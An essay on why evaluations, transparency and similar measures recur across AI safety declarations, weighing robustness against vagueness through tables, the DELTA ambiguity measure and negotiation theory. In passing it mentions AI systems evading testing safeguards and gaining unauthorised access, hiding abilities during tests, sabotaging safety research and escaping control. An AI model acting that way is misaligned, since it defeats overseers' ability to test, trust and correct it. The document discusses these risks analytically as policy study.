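# Do the same measures recur across AI consensus documents because they are vague?

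## Which AI safety documents repeat the same measures?

An AI consensus document is a text that several governments, companies or experts jointly sign or endorse, setting out how they think people should handle the risks of artificial intelligence. Such documents include summit declarations, joint pledges by AI companies and collective statements by scientists. The best-known early example is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a summit in England in November 2023. Like that declaration, most later texts deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

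A measure here is an action that signatories ask somebody to take, such as testing a model before release. The same few measures recur across the documents. Signatories ask for evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and for transparency, which usually means that developers disclose something about their models. They often also ask for the reporting of serious incidents, human control over AI systems, and cooperation between countries. Whether this repetition is a reason to think the measures are good depends on why they recur.

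### Texts that governments endorse

None of these five texts is a treaty, and none creates a legal duty for the states behind it.

- Bletchley Declaration, November 2023. The British government hosted the summit and led the drafting, and governments endorsed the result.
- Seoul Declaration, May 2024. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the meeting, and the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the text. An annex deals with cooperation between AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test models.
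- Paris summit statement, February 2025. France hosted. Germany, India and China were among the signatories and the United States and Britain stayed out, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.
- New Delhi declaration, February 2026. India hosted the summit, and governments again were the endorsing parties.
- The Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September 2026. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it, and heads of state and government, foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission signed. The full text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

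The wording of the September call reveals little about its force. Its signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but the call itself is not binding. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports, it does not create a testing regime or set the technical thresholds at which governments would step in.

### Texts that companies sign

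- Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the Seoul summit, and AI companies from several continents signed. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the commitments are voluntary.
- The White House accord, September 2026. The White House and leading AI companies released it as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It too is voluntary, though Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* contains an interesting qualification: because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, might be able to punish a company that breaks them.
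- The Paris Call, 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the meeting behind it. Both states and companies signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and some research groups lent support. The text is available as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding, and the Dutch government, which republished it as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), files it under diplomatic statements.

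### Texts by scientists

- The International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023. Senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue a short joint statement after each meeting. They sign as individuals and bind nobody.
- The Singapore Consensus, 2025. An eight-person planning committee wrote a draft, and more than 100 participants at a conference that April commented on it over several rounds. Contributors took part in an individual capacity, as Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, make explicit.
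- The Singapore Consensus, 2026. After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list with contributors from 13 countries. They describe it as a consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document".

A government that asks for evaluations wants somebody to carry them out, whereas the Singapore Consensus often lists evaluations because existing tests are not good enough and someone should fund better ones. A simple word count would treat these different requests as the same.

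The eleven entries are a selection. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists many more international texts, including UN General Assembly resolutions, the UN's Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Most of these cover more than catastrophic risk.

### Five measures in eight texts

The table below compares eight of the documents. "Yes" means that a document names the measure, or a plain equivalent, among those its signatories support, regardless of how strong or exact the request is. The International Dialogues entry covers only the first statement, from Ditchley Park in England. The White House accord entry covers the four commitments as the Cato Institute summarises them.

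| Text | Evaluations | Transparency | Incident reporting | Human control | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| International Dialogues, Ditchley, 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
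| White House accord, 2026 | yes | no | no | unclear | no |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris Call, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Several of these entries count equivalent measures rather than exact matches. The Ditchley scientists wanted developers to share risk assessments with the authorities, which counts here as transparency, and governments to track AI incidents, which counts as incident reporting. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the Paris Call's developers promise mechanisms for interrupting their systems, which counts as human control. The White House accord's "robust internal controls" are company procedures for monitoring models, and it is debatable whether these amount to human control over an AI system. Its evaluation entry is also generous, since each company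 must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has kept its promises, but the auditor need not test a model.

The same measures recur often, but not everywhere. Evaluations and transparency each appear in seven of the eight texts, international cooperation in six, human control in five and incident reporting in four. Among the six texts that governments or companies signed, only the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Call, both from late 2026, include incident reporting, although the annex to the Seoul Declaration had already mentioned monitoring safety incidents in 2024. Incident reporting was included in late 2026 because by then there were incidents to report. The leaders who signed the September call refer to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

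The eight texts are also not fully independent of one another. The opening paragraphs of the Paris Call list earlier texts it builds on, including the Seoul company commitments and the Finnish-Norwegian call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names six signatory countries, and all but France had already signed the September call. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in the first International Dialogue and sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio also attended the Paris Call meeting.

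The groups also take ideas from each other. Song and colleagues built their 2025 list partly from research agendas by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British AI Security Institute. If scientists recommend evaluations after reading OpenAI's agenda, and OpenAI then signs a declaration in favour of evaluations, the two endorsements are closer to one opinion repeated than to two independent opinions. Some of the repetition is therefore copying, which would happen whether or not the measure was any good.

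### Threat models

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause catastrophe. (In computer security, the term refers more narrowly to how attackers might carry out an attack, and Bengio and colleagues use it that way when discussing cyber risk.) Two threat models dominate these documents.

In misuse, people use an AI system to do harm, and the system does what they want. Someone with little training might use a model to help make a pathogen, or a criminal group might use one to break into a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration refers to "intentional misuse" and to unintended problems of control, and the Paris Call's signatories want evaluations to cover both.

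A measure is robust if it reduces risk under several different threat models. Many sensible measures are not robust. Bengio and colleagues recommend screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a pathogen but would do little about an AI system that was secretly sabotaging its developer's safety research. They also want better methods for verifying the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. These methods could help a company keep control of its own models, but they would do little to stop a terrorist who had downloaded a model and was running it at home.

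Evaluations look more promising, because Bengio and colleagues recommend them for both biological misuse and loss of control. For biological misuse they want "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. For loss of control they want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities. Both are called evaluations, but they are quite different pieces of work. A company could carry out excellent uplift studies, ignore the problem of models that hide their abilities, and truthfully say that it evaluates its models.

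### Two explanations for the repetition

The first explanation is that the measures recur because they are robust. Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

1. The people and organisations behind the documents worry about different threat models.
2. Each of them supports a measure only if they expect it to reduce the risk they worry about.
3. A measure that all of them support is therefore one that they expect, between them, to help under every threat model.
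4. Their expectations are informed, so the measure probably does help under every threat model.

It is reasonable to argue that people can agree on safety measures while disagreeing about the future. A government that fears bioterrorism and a scientist who fears runaway AI systems can both support testing models without settling which danger is more likely. If the argument holds, policymakers can act on the common measures before that dispute is resolved.

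Each step can fail, though. The first is weaker than it looks because many signatories already accept both threat models, so their shared worries could explain why they agree on remedies. The second ignores other motives for signing, such as diplomacy, publicity or the wish to head off something stricter. Signatories may also back a measure because it barely affects their competitive position. Bengio and colleagues say that agreeing on a research agenda and sharing much of the results "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". That would explain why rivals agree on it even if the research turned out to be only slightly useful. The fourth step assumes that the signatories are good judges of the measures, several of which nobody has yet tried at scale.

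The third step assumes that everyone who supports "evaluations" or "transparency" supports the same thing. According to the second explanation, the measures recur because the words are loose enough for each signatory to read its own policy into them, so nobody has committed to anything in particular. A company that already publishes a summary of its tests can sign the same sentence endorsing transparency as a government that wants to see every test result before release, and the company can carry on as before.

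There is some direct evidence that measures recur because they are vague. Stubb said he would personally like a new UN body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he left the institutional form open because some parties had reservations about the UN. As an organiser, he chose looser wording to keep signatories. This evidence concerns only the proposed institution, however, and the same signatories were considerably more definite about testing, asking that evaluators have "sufficient access to assess risks".

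*Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, shows more clearly how people can sign the same document while wanting different things. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for steering the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them attached. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. All three can sincerely support developing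 "tools", but it is hard to see which specific tool they would all accept.

Song and colleagues found that even researchers used "a variety of non-equivalent definitions" for the field's basic terms, so they included a glossary that applied only to their own text. Diplomats can rarely do this, because a glossary would reopen disagreements they had avoided by using the same words.

Both explanations could be true. Testing models before release could reduce both misuse and loss of control, and governments could still describe it so loosely that no company has to change what it does. But the explanations imply different outcomes when somebody fills in the details. If governments and companies agree on testing because it helps under every threat model, most of them should still agree once a draft names the tests, the models and the consequences of failing. If they agree because the word is vague,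 signatories should start to drop out as soon as those details appear.

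## What makes the wording of a measure vague?

People may call a declaration vague for several reasons. A key word may have no sharp boundary or may have two meanings. The wording may be so broad that it covers almost everything. Or the sentence may leave out something people need to know to act on it. These problems need different fixes, and broad wording often doesn't need fixing.

### Vague, ambiguous, general and incomplete wording

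Most philosophers think that a word is vague because it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. If a group of governments calls for "adequate testing" of frontier models, for example, a year of work by several independent teams would be adequate on any reading, and five minutes of typing questions into a chatbot would not. But competent readers could classify many testing programmes between these two either way.

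A vague word has no natural cut-off. If 500 hours of testing are adequate, 499 hours surely are too, since one hour can hardly make the difference. But repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that one hour is adequate. This is the sorites paradox, which philosophers usually illustrate with grains of sand and heaps. A government that wants to enforce "adequate" has to choose a cut-off, and its choice will look somewhat arbitrary.

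Uncertainty about a case can come from missing information as well as from vague wording. A regulator who has read only a two-page summary of a company's tests may be unable to tell whether they were adequate, and reading the full records might settle the question. But two regulators who have read every record may still disagree, because nobody has decided what "adequate" means at that level of detail.

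"Open" poses a different problem because it is ambiguous, with several distinct meanings. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration in favour of "open" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). An open model may be one that anyone can download and run, or one whose code and training data are public as well. An open market is one that new companies can enter, which would fit the same signatories' warning against "market concentration". A company can also be open, in the sense of frank, about models it doesn't let others download. The choice between these meanings matters a lot for safety, because publishing a model for download removes most of the developer's power to stop misuse, while publishing test results removes none.

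Drafters can clear up an ambiguity by stating which existing meaning they intend, but they cannot make a vague word precise this way. The encyclopedia's example is "child": a speaker can explain that he meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring, but he cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, an official who announces after a summit that "adequate" means at least 500 hours is proposing a new rule, which the signatories may well reject, rather than reporting what they agreed.

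Wording can also be general, which means that it covers many cases without leaving doubt about any of them. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers, and none of them is a borderline case. "All models" is nearly as clear. "Model" has some borderline cases, such as a spreadsheet formula that predicts next month's sales, but a company that committed to testing all models could not claim that its newest chatbot was exempt. If signatories object to "all models", they probably object because it is clear and would require too much of them.

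People often mistake generality for ambiguity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a man with three sisters says he is going to visit one of them. Leaving out which sister may annoy a listener who wants to know where he is going, but his statement has one clear meaning.

Leaving out a detail is a fault when someone needs that detail to comply. *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) classifies this as a separate type of unclear wording, called incompleteness. In one of its examples, American rules on electronic health records require software to let "certain users" adjust its warnings about drug interactions. Both words are clear, but an engineer cannot build the software without knowing which users are meant. "Testing before release is essential" has the same gap, because the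 noun "testing" lets the drafter avoid naming who must do it.

One word can have several of these features at once. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) give the example of "harmful", a common word in rules for AI systems. It is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. Specifying emotional harm removes this ambiguity but leaves the word vague, because it is often unclear whether a remark is hurtful enough to count.

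Classifying such faults by eye is unreliable. Massey and colleagues gave 17 technologists and policy analysts on a graduate course a list of six types of unclear wording and asked them to look for examples in 104 lines of the health-records rules. In 50 minutes the participants found an average of about 33 problems each, roughly one for every three lines, but they did not agree strongly on the number or type. The group was small and read only one regulation. Even so, a critic who judges wording vague by impression should expect other careful readers to judge it differently.

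### The six details

It is easier to check a clause for specific missing details. Anyone carrying out a safety measure, or checking that others have, needs to know six things: who must act, on which models, when, by what test or threshold, who sees the result, and what follows from it.

The table applies them to two versions of a testing clause. The abstract version, "developers should evaluate models before deployment", resembles the wording of many declarations. The concrete version, including its numbers, is invented for illustration. Its test is an uplift study, which measures how much help a model gives.

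| Detail | Abstract clause | Concrete clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "developers" | the company that trained the model |
| On which models | "models" | models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations |
| When | "before deployment" | at least 30 days before anyone outside the company gets access |
| By what test or threshold | "evaluate" | an uplift study in which novices with the model complete at most 10 percentage points more steps of a set laboratory task than novices with a search engine |
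| Who sees the result | missing | the national AI safety institute |
| What follows from it | missing | the company may not release a model that exceeds the threshold |

The abstract clause covers four of the six, most of them only vaguely. A start-up that adapts a model it has downloaded may or may not be a "developer". "Models" is general and fairly clear. "Deployment" could mean a public launch, a preview for selected customers or use by the company's own staff. The clause sets no standard for "evaluate", so a company that finds a serious danger and launches anyway has still evaluated its model. The clause also doesn't require anyone to see the result, and it attaches no consequences to it.

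A clause's vagueness does not depend on whether it is binding. Replacing "should" with "must" in the abstract clause would not supply any of the missing details, and a non-binding declaration could include all six.

A precise clause can still be weak. If the drafters raised the training threshold above anything a company had ever attempted, the concrete clause would be just as clear, but nobody would have to do anything. Drafters may also leave out a detail deliberately. Massey and colleagues point out that lawyers may write "reasonable" encryption because a named technical standard could be out of date in a few years. A named AI test could become outdated even sooner.

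### Measuring disagreement about a text

Checking a measure for the six details shows what its drafter left out, but not how much readers will disagree about its meaning. Readers might all fill a gap in the same way, and they might be evenly divided over one word in a clause that includes all six details.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the disagreement directly, with a method called DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity). The paper uses "ambiguity" for any disagreement about how a text applies, so a high score can come from a vague word, an ambiguous word or a missing detail.

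The idea is close to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, under which a proposition is vague when there are possible situations that the speaker would not definitely have regarded as "excluded or allowed". DELTA uses a panel of readers to answer a similar question. Peirce did not count uncertainty that comes from a reader's ignorance, whereas a DELTA score rises whenever readers disagree, even if some of them have misunderstood the text.

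The method has five steps.

1. The researcher collects several policies on one subject. A policy here is any text about what people may or must do, and it can be a single sentence.
2. The researcher collects cases, which are short descriptions of things that somebody might do.
3. The researcher recruits readers with different outlooks. Dong and colleagues call them raters.
4. Each reader answers two questions about each pairing of a policy and a case: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it?
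5. The researcher turns the answers into a score for each case, and averages the case scores to get the score of the policy.

Step 4 needs both questions because readers do not always conclude that a policy permits whatever it does not prohibit. Dong and colleagues imagine a school rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course. The rule does not prohibit this, but some readers will hesitate to conclude that it permits it. Answers of "permitted" and "not prohibited" give a judgment of 1, "not permitted" and "prohibited" give 0, and any other combination gives 0.5.

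Let x be the mean judgment of all the readers on one case. The case score is 4x(1 − x). If we draw two verdicts independently from the panel, the chance that one is "permitted" and the other "prohibited" is 2x(1 − x). This chance peaks at one half, when x = 0.5, so doubling it gives a score that runs from 0 to 1. The score rises quickly with disagreement, and one dissenter among ten readers is enough to raise it from 0 to 0.36.

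The following invented figures are the mean judgments a panel might reach on four cases under the two testing clauses above. In each case, the company trained the model itself, and the model is above the training threshold.

| Case | Abstract clause: mean judgment | Score | Concrete clause: mean judgment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The company releases the model after one afternoon of in-house tests | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
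| B. The company passes the uplift study two months before release and reports the result, but never checks whether the model can hide its abilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| C. Outside contractors use the model for a month before the company runs any tests | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D. The company does everything in case B and also checks for hidden abilities | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (DELTA score) | | 0.625 | | 0.19 |

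The concrete clause stays above zero because the panel still has to decide whether a contractor is "outside the company". Most of these invented readers think a contractor is not, but a quarter think a contractor is. Filling in all six details reduces the room for dispute, but the added words can also be disputed.

In Case B, the drafters made the clause more precise and removed a disagreement, but they did so by dropping a threat model that some readers thought the text covered. Under the abstract clause, a quarter of the panel think that a company has not really evaluated its model if it ignores the danger of losing control of it. Nobody thinks so under the concrete clause, which is plainly about misuse alone.

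### Undecided readers and divided readers

A case score can be high because no reader can tell what the policy implies, or because each reader is quite sure but different readers are sure of different things. Dong and colleagues show that the score is exactly the sum of a part due to indecision within readers and a part due to disagreement between them. When judgments are 0, 0.5 or 1, the first part is the share of readers whose judgment is 0.5. The second part is four times the variance of the judgments, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

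Suppose the panel has only four members and is judging case A under the abstract clause. If two are sure that one afternoon of tests complies and two are sure that it does not, their judgments are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance is 0.25, and the whole score of 1 comes from disagreement between readers. If all four are undecided, their judgments are all 0.5, the variance is zero, and the same score of 1 comes entirely from indecision. Judgments of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 would also give a score of 1, half from each source.

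Psychologists find the same two patterns with ordinary words. When asked whether a lift is a vehicle, people disagree with one another and are inconsistent in their own answers, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

For consensus documents, disagreement between confident readers is more revealing than indecision. If the same measures recur because each signatory reads its own policy into them, each signatory should find the text clear and be surprised by what the others think it means. Undecided readers know that something is missing, so they can ask for a better draft or sign knowing that they are putting off an argument.

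Redrafting can reduce the disagreement, at least when the readers are language models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a panel of language models disagreed about whether responses complied with each of the written principles that companies use to train AI systems, such as a principle to minimise harm. Rewriting the principles to reduce the disagreement and instructing the panel on how to interpret them each made the verdicts significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Legal systems do something similar when agencies issue detailed regulations under a loosely worded statute, or when courts settle what it means. A summit declaration usually has no agency or court to do this, so its wording tends to stay vague.

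### How well DELTA has held up

Because recruiting a panel of people for every text is expensive, Dong and colleagues also built an automated version in which language models stand in for the readers and can write the cases too. They invented the readers in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and had the model write a short paragraph about each one's values before giving any verdicts.

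To check the simulated scores against human ones, they wrote 20 possible university policies on speech. Some follow the legal test for incitement to violence, while others are platitudes, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The test cases were 20 real controversies from American campuses, including one over a professor who displayed a flag supporting the police on his office door. Each policy had 30 readers, all American adults and split evenly between Republicans, Independents and Democrats, who judged the cases under it. They were told to apply the policy like a referee and to set aside what they thought of the speech or the policy. Otherwise, the scores could easily have measured political disagreement about the flag instead of disagreement about the policy's text.

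The rank correlation between simulated and human scores for the 20 policies was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Dong and colleagues call this moderate. It suggests that the simulated scores partly reflect human judgments, but the simulation is not reliable enough to tell which of two similar clauses is clearer.

Simpler methods did worse. One used a dictionary of about 40,000 words that people had rated from abstract to concrete, and averaged the ratings of the words in each policy. These averages had little relationship with how much human readers disagreed. Asking a language model to rate the ambiguity of each policy directly did slightly better, but the association was still weak, even when the model was told to imagine how people with different views might disagree.

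Text that sounds decisive can still be ambiguous. "Developers must publish the percentage of dangerous requests that each model refuses" contains a "must", a number and a duty to publish, yet two companies could draw up entirely different lists of dangerous requests. Text that sounds loose can also be clear enough in practice. Dong and colleagues built artificial examples of both, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten policies sounded vague but depended on a distinction that all the simulated readers drew in the same way, and ten sounded exact but contained a term the readers disagreed about. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings by a language model produced nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed the test to make the direct ratings fail, so it shows that a text can sound more or less precise than it is in practice,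 but not how often this happens.

The human check covers one subject in one country, and the study deliberately balanced its readers only by party affiliation. The readers who matter for an AI declaration are officials, company lawyers and auditors, who know more and have much stronger reasons to prefer one reading. Dong and colleagues also made no human comparison for the public-consultation statements they later used to test whether ambiguity wins support.

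Scores are comparable only when the cases and readers are the same. The invented scores of 0.625 and 0.19 can be compared because one panel judged the same four cases under both clauses. Adding ten easy cases on which everyone agreed would lower the abstract clause's score to 0.18, below the concrete clause's original score, without any change in the wording of either clause. The concrete clause's score would also fall, to about 0.05, so the abstract clause would still score higher.

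Irrelevant cases distort scores in the opposite direction. A reader asked whether a commitment to truth allows a flag on an office door may reasonably answer that it neither permits nor prohibits the flag. If every reader gives that answer, the case gets the maximum score of 1, even though nobody is confused. Scoring a testing clause on cases about incident reporting would produce a falsely high score for the same reason.

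## Does vague wording make agreement easier to reach?

The vagueness explanation assumes, as many people do, that loose wording makes a text easier to sign. If that is false, vagueness can't explain why so many governments and companies endorse evaluations and transparency, however loosely they describe them. The evidence is mixed, and the best measurements are of ordinary citizens rather than diplomats.

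### Agreement on actions and agreement on principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes two ways people with deep disagreements can still agree. They may agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein thinks such agreements are crucial to writing constitutions. People may also agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about the reasons for it, and he thinks life under an existing constitution depends on this.

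Sunstein uses "incompletely theorized" both for agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why and for agreement on a principle among people who disagree about what it requires. It is clearer to keep the term for the first kind and call the second "incompletely specified".

Suppose one government fears terrorists with bioweapons and another fears AI systems that escape human control. Both want an independent laboratory to test every frontier model for 30 days before release, and both would block any model that failed. Their agreement is incompletely theorized, and it supports the robustness explanation because governments with different threat models expect the same action to help.

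Now suppose the same two governments sign a sentence saying that frontier models should undergo "adequate testing". The first means uplift studies, the second means tests for hidden abilities, and neither would accept the other's tests as adequate. They have an incompletely specified agreement, as the vagueness explanation predicts.

It is hard to tell from a sentence alone whether its signatories agree on a particular action or on an abstract principle. "Test models before release" is specific compared with "make AI safe", but abstract compared with a clause that names a laboratory task and a deadline. To find out, we would have to ask the signatories about actual cases and see whether their answers match, as the DELTA method does with its readers.

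Negotiators can also get past a stalemate by being more specific. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people in legal disputes who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Two governments may never agree on whether an AI system could permanently escape human control, but they might still agree that a company must tell the authorities within three days if one of its AI agents breaks into somebody else's servers. The more precise wording helps because they no longer need to discuss the theory. Drafters who disagree about why something matters may therefore do better to write more precisely, though those who disagree about what to do may be tempted to be vague.

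### How open wording can attract signatories

He and colleagues note that ambiguity can help a statute pass because each drafter can read their preferred meaning into it. Dong and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which ambiguity postpones a disagreement until someone has to apply the text to a case. Drafters in the first account may not notice that they disagree, while those in the second may know it.

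Suppose two governments, A and B, are negotiating a sentence about testing. Compared with having no sentence, A gains 2 points and B loses 1 if the strict reading later prevails. If the loose reading prevails, A loses 1, because a weak text takes pressure off companies, and B gains 1. B would therefore reject a sentence that spelled out the strict reading, and A would reject one that spelled out the loose reading.

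Suppose the sentence leaves the matter open, and let p be the chance that the strict reading prevails. A expects to gain 2p − (1 − p), which is positive if p is above one third. B expects to gain −p + (1 − p), which is positive if p is below one half. If both think p is 0.4, each expects to gain 0.2, so both knowingly accept the gamble and sign.

If B stood to lose 2 points under the strict reading, B would sign only if it thought p was below one third. No single estimate of p would then lead both governments to sign. They could both accept the vague sentence only if their estimates differed, for example if A put p at 0.6 and B put it at 0.2, and at least one of them would be wrong about the odds.

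A precise compromise might also satisfy both governments. A sentence requiring a moderate amount of testing could leave each slightly better off and would spare them the later argument. Vague wording is most useful when there is no acceptable middle position, or when negotiators don't have time to look for one.

Diplomats call the deliberate use of vague wording constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger. The best-known example is Resolution 242, which the United Nations Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, after the Six-Day War. The English text calls on Israel to withdraw its forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has argued that the missing "the" means it need not leave all of them. Arab governments have argued that it must, and the French text, which has "des territoires occupés", fits their reading more easily. A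 version that settled the question would probably have failed. Governments were still arguing about what the resolution meant half a century later.

Drafters may also leave wording vague only because a precise standard would soon be outdated, so vague text does not prove that anyone used vagueness to get a signature.

### The law of the least ambitious program

A drafter facing a reluctant party can also weaken the text without making it vaguer. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 study of how countries managed fishing in the north-east Atlantic. Under this law, when a measure needs the agreement of every significant party and the parties judge it purely on its own merits, they will adopt nothing more ambitious than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

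Suppose five governments are deciding how many days of outside testing a model should undergo before release. The longest periods they would accept are 60, 45, 30, 20 and 5 days. If all five must agree, the longest period they can agree on is 5 days, the lowest common denominator.

An agreement to allow 5 days for testing is weak but clear. A government that would have accepted 60 days has to explain to its voters why it signed up to 5. If the text says "sufficient time for testing" instead, that government can avoid the embarrassment, and the most reluctant government can carry on as before. Underdal's law predicts weak agreements, and vague wording can make a weak agreement harder to recognise.

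Negotiators can avoid the law's effect by breaking one of its conditions. One method is a side payment, in which the more enthusiastic parties compensate a reluctant one with money or a concession on another subject, so that it no longer judges the measure on its own merits. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, richer countries have financed a fund since the early 1990s to help developing countries replace harmful chemicals. The treaty also gave developing countries ten more years to comply, so their difficulties did not delay everyone else.

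Negotiators may also allow opt-outs. In the testing example, four governments could commit to 20 days while the fifth signed the rest of the text and recorded an exception. Britain and Denmark ratified the Maastricht Treaty this way, without committing to the single European currency.

Alternatively, the willing parties can go ahead alone. If the 5-day government leaves, the remaining four can agree on 20 days, and if the next most reluctant government leaves too, the other three can agree on 30. In 1985, five of the European Community's ten members (France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) signed the Schengen Agreement on open borders. Most of the other five joined later.

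AI declarations only partly meet the conditions of the law. A host can publish a declaration without a reluctant state, as France did in 2025. But a host will treat some states' consent as essential if it wants a long list of signatories, or thinks the text is pointless without the countries where the leading AI companies are based. Drafters also have little need for formal opt-outs in a voluntary text. If governments promise to test models "as appropriate", each can decide that testing is inappropriate in an awkward case without publicly asking for an exception.

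### Abstract principles and specific cases

If abstract wording makes agreement easier, people who endorse the same principle should disagree more when someone spells out what it involves. Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested this with American voters in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*. Political theorists at the time often claimed that democracy needs a broad consensus on fundamental principles, but few had checked whether one existed.

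The researchers randomly sampled one per cent of registered voters in each of two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Interviewers first asked whether the voters agreed with five abstract statements: one that democracy is the best form of government, two about majority rule and two about minority rights. Agreement ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%.

The interviewers also asked about ten statements that applied the same principles to particular situations. None reached 90% agreement in either town or in the two samples combined. Prothro and Grigg treated an answer as democratic if it followed from the abstract principles. The table gives the ten statements in shortened form.

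| Specific statement | Answer that follows from the principles | Where most voters gave the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | disagree | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects | disagree | both towns |
| White people should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office | disagree | neither town |
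| People should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | disagree | both towns |
| A body like the American Medical Association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | agree | both towns |
| A person may make a speech in the city against churches and religion | agree | neither town |
| A person may make a speech in favour of government ownership of big industries | agree | neither town |
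| An admitted Communist may make a speech in favour of Communism | agree | Tallahassee |
| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | disagree | neither town |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | disagree | both towns |

In both Ann Arbor and Tallahassee, voters were closer to an even split than to unanimity on six of the ten statements. Education made the biggest difference, and highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers to every question, but they did not reach a consensus either. They had almost unanimously agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, yet 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would have kept people who paid no tax from voting in a referendum on tax-supported projects.

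Prothro and Grigg's findings are good evidence that people can agree on principles and disagree on their applications, but much weaker evidence that vagueness is the cause. "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" is general, but it plainly covers citizens who pay no tax, and Prothro and Grigg describe the logical connection as virtually self-evident. The voters seem to have accepted a fairly clear principle and rejected one of its consequences. They may never have thought about that consequence, or they may have cared more about something else, such as keeping Communists out of office.

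The same thing could happen with an AI declaration. A government might sincerely endorse testing "all models" before release, and object only when a foreign inspector asks for a model from a domestic company it favours. Even if the clause were clearly worded, its signatories would have agreed with only the easy cases in mind, because nobody had raised the hard one.

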